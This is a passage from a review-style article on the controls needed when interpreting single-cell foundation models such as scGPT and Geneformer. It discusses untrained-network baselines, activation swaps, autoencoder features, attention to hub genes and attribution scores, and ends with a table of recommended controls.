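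Depth is also partly biological. Zhang, Yang and Li point out that the shares of mitochondrial and ribosomal RNA reflect both the quality of a measurement and the cell's metabolism, and larger or more active cells contain more RNA to detect. Removing all information about depth from an embedding could therefore remove real differences between cells. They recommend instead that evaluations measure what a model adds to a baseline built from depth and cell type. This would be a useful test for Kendiukhov's blood map. Blood cells tend to express fewer genes as they mature, so ordering them by the number of detected genes might recover part of the developmental path. His benchmark did not include that baseline.

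### Untrained networks

An untrained transformer is a demanding control because it still places similar inputs close together. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) therefore uses an ESM-2 with random weights to measure how much of a probe's score comes from sequence similarity alone. In cells, Zhang, Yang and Li found that a random projection of the list of detected genes separated cell types with a macro-F1 of 0.45, about as well as their untrained transformers did.

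The same control can give opposite results for two models. *Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models* trained probes to sort cells from 424 donors into four age classes, so random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.25.

| Frozen model | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 0.344 | 0.236 |
| scGPT, layer 9 | 0.276 | 0.278 |

Geneformer's age signal therefore came from pretraining, and the faint signal in scGPT's ninth layer did not. But simpler models of gene expression predicted age as well as the foundation models did.

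*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to build molecules and found that an untrained copy encoded every chemical property tested almost as well. For drug-likeness, the trained network scored 0.586 and the untrained copy 0.581. The paper does not treat these scores as evidence of learned chemistry.

Untrained networks also help in judging virtual gene deletions, in which researchers remove a gene from a cell's input and treat the shift in the embedding as a sign of the gene's importance. When Zhang, Yang and Li averaged embeddings over genes, the gene's frequency, its expression bin and the number of visible genes explained 93% to 96% of the size of the shift in untrained networks, but 27% to 49% after training. On simulated data with 40 planted regulators, the size of the shift identified the regulators with an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.52 for gene frequency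 alone. The shift therefore carries some learned signal, but measuring how much requires a comparison with gene frequency.

### Swapping states between cells

Swaps test whether a network uses information that a probe can decode. The researcher runs cells A and B through the network, stops at one layer, replaces part of A's internal vector with the matching part of B's, and lets the network finish:

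$$h_A' = h_A + P\,(h_B - h_A).$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the directions chosen for the swap. If the network's output depends on those directions, the result for A should move towards the result for B.

Zhang, Yang and Li trained a linear probe to decode the three-number cell state in the controlled networks. At layer 5 the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.87, compared with 0.51 in an untrained network. They then swapped different parts of the internal vectors.

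| What they swapped | Share of the output difference transferred |
|---|---|
| The whole state | 89% |
| Three random directions | 0.53% |
| The three directions the probe reads | 0.23% |

Swapping along the directions that made the cell state easy to decode changed the output less than swapping along random ones. This can happen if a network stores the same information twice, and the probe reads one copy while later layers read only the other. The probe is then accurate, but swapping along its directions does nothing. The experiment therefore does not imply that the network ignores the cell state. The researchers also ran the swaps on their small networks, not on pretrained scGPT.

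Researchers can also use distributed alignment search, which trains the directions themselves so that a swap has the intended effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that users of the method treat a good fit as sufficient evidence that the network implements the proposed computation. That inference is risky. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" that arises when a swap combines a direction that tracks the feature but has no effect with one that affects the output but normally stays constant.

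Swapping part of one cell's state into another can create an effect that is absent in real cells. For example, a state might have two coordinates. The first is 0 in cell A and 2 in cell B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every real cell, but later layers respond strongly when it changes. Replacing A's component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ with B's changes A's vector from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The output then changes because the second coordinate has a value that never occurs in real data.

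Zhang, Yang and Li found that in late layers, the trained directions transferred more than a swap of the whole state, which should be the maximum. Directions trained in untrained networks did the same, with a transfer of 172%. Anyone reporting a successful trained swap should therefore repeat the search in an untrained network.

### Random directions and hub genes

In Kendiukhov's atlas of sparse autoencoder features, about half of the features from Geneformer and a third of those from scGPT matched known gene sets. To find out how many matches to expect without any training, Zhang, Yang and Li compared autoencoders with 1,024 features against 1,024 random directions, setting negative values to zero.

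| Network and layer | Trained features that match a gene set | Random directions that match a gene set |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled network, layer 3 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| Controlled network, layer 6 | 12.6% | 39.8% |
| scGPT, layer 6 | 40.4% | 43.3% |
| scGPT, layer 12 | 35.1% | 50.5% |

If a network places related genes near one another, almost any direction will pick out a related group, so we can learn little about the autoencoder from a high match rate. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the same data, fewer than 5% of the features reappeared. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that 30% reappeared for a language model, though the two studies may define a match differently. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a related failure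 for language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a tougher control, in which some of the autoencoder's directions are chosen at random and stay fixed while the rest of it trains as usual.

These results cast more doubt on the gene-set labels than on Kendiukhov's deletion experiments, in which removing a feature mainly changed predictions for genes in its own theme. The matching control for those experiments would be to delete random directions. His autoencoders were also larger, so the percentages may not apply to them exactly.

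Attention maps have a comparable problem with hub genes, which appear in many regulatory links. Zhang, Yang and Li split the attention between genes $i$ and $j$ into a part for each gene and a remainder for the pair:

$$A_{ij} = m_i + m_j + R_{ij}.$$

Only the pair remainder $R_{ij}$ can indicate that one particular gene regulates another. The test used 715 regulatory pairs from TRRUST, a curated database, and unrelated pairs matched for how often the genes appear in cells. In the controlled networks, the single-gene parts reached an AUROC of up to 0.80, while the pair remainder typically scored between 0.51 and 0.53. Adding up how many TRRUST links each gene has gave an AUROC of 0.996, because both genes in a true pair are in the database by definition.

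Pretrained Geneformer does somewhat better. Kendiukhov compared its attention with a real regulatory network and got an AUROC of 0.76. With rewired networks, in which every gene keeps its number of links but not its partners, the AUROC was 0.69, so most but not all of the signal comes from hubs, the genes with many links.

Across 14,734 tested pairs of a gene and a DNA segment that might control it, the similarity scores of ChromFound, another chromatin model, reached an AUROC of 0.868. After Zhang, Yang and Li matched the pairs for distance along the DNA, the figure fell to 0.533. A direct measure of chromatin activity had an AUROC of 0.782 before matching and 0.798 after, so matching does not remove every signal.

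### Attribution scores

Attribution methods divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Integrated Gradients, a common one, multiplies each input's difference from a neutral baseline by the average gradient along the path between them. scGPT-style models add a gene's identity vector to its value vector before the first layer, so both receive the same gradient, and their credit depends largely on how far each vector is from its baseline. Zhang, Yang and Li trained networks in which the gene identities were random on every pass, so they carried no information. Integrated Gradients still assigned identity 75% to 95% of the credit.

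Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through the network. They froze scGPT and Cell2Sentence, a family of language models that read cells as lists of gene names, and trained linear probes to name cell types. The genes with the highest relevance matched known marker genes much better than the most highly expressed genes. For subtypes of blood cells, the match was also better when the prediction was correct. This is encouraging, but the probes were trained on cell-type labels, which the expression ranking didn't use. A linear classifier trained on raw expression would be a fairer comparison, since it would also give weight to markers.

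Another experiment used simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully known regulatory network. scGPT was pretrained on these cells and combined with State's perturbation module. One relevance score, which traces a prediction back to the perturbed gene in the undisturbed cell, identified direct regulatory links better than expected from 999 rewired networks ($p = 0.001$), but did not distinguish activating from repressing links.

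The result weakened when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues imitated a realistic case, in which a biologist knows the regulators of only the six genes that respond most to each perturbation. All the scores beat random targets and shuffled perturbations, but none significantly beat rewired networks. The scores identified genes that respond strongly but did not separate direct targets from indirect ones. A researcher who used only the first two controls on a real dataset would probably have reported a discovery.

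### Two automated searches of scGPT's geometry

Kendiukhov's two large screens of scGPT's gene vectors show how much a conclusion depends on the control. In his screen of 183 hypotheses, the main axis in the last layer separated secreted proteins from proteins inside the cell, and only 0.4% of random reassignments of gene names gave as strong a separation. Known regulatory pairs also lay close together on axes 2 to 4, but not after he removed the effect of co-expression. A weaker signal remained on axes 5 to 7, which peaked at an AUROC of 0.602 in the first layer and faded with depth.

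He argues that training concentrated the vectors onto a few axes, because shuffling the vectors' entries destroyed this pattern. But shuffling would also destroy the pattern in an untrained network, so the test can't show that training caused it. He also didn't correct for testing 183 hypotheses, of which about nine would pass a 5% threshold by chance if none were true. Finally, he didn't include a simple baseline. Zhang, Yang and Li did, and found that scGPT's stored gene vectors recovered shared gene functions with an AUROC of 0.595, while vectors computed from which genes are detected together reached 0.602.

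The screen of 141 hypotheses used stricter controls, and the table gives examples of their effect.

| Control | What it preserves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled vector entries | The spread of values in each dimension | Loops in the arrangement of genes were significant in 11 of 12 layers for lung |
| Rewired neighbour graph | Each gene's number of neighbours | The loops were significant in 0 of 24 tests |
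| Pairs matched for co-expression | The strength of co-expression | The gain from one distance measure fell from 0.017 to 0.008 |
| The toughest of all controls at once | | The remaining signal was positive in immune tissue and negative in both lung datasets |

The result that held up best, a gain of 0.094 in AUROC, came from combining scGPT's geometry with TRRUST annotations, so it is weak evidence about what the model's vectors contain by themselves. Kendiukhov gives most weight to the agreement between scGPT and Geneformer, whose gene vectors had a canonical correlation of 0.80 after alignment. The quirks of a single network can't explain this agreement, but it could still reflect co-expression, because both models learned from the same kind of data.

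### Controls for a claim of extraction

The right baseline depends on the task. For perturbation prediction, *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* recommends largely the same additive, average, no-change and linear baselines that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used. Showing that biological structure came from a frozen model also requires the following controls.

| Control | Alternative it rules out |
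|---|---|
| The same readout on an untrained copy of the model | The architecture merely passes on the input |
| The same readout on detected genes, principal components or a co-expression table | Simple statistics of the data already contain the structure |
| Comparison with a baseline of depth and broad cell type | The readout tracks measurement quality or obvious categories |
| Shuffled or permuted inputs | The readout or adaptor ignores the biological input |
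| A control task with random labels | The probe learned the task by itself |
| Swaps compared with random directions and an untrained network | The information is decodable but unused, or the swap created the effect |
| Rewired networks and matched negative pairs | Hub genes, frequent genes or nearby DNA explain the match |
| A test on untouched data, with a count of everything tried | The search found a pattern by chance |
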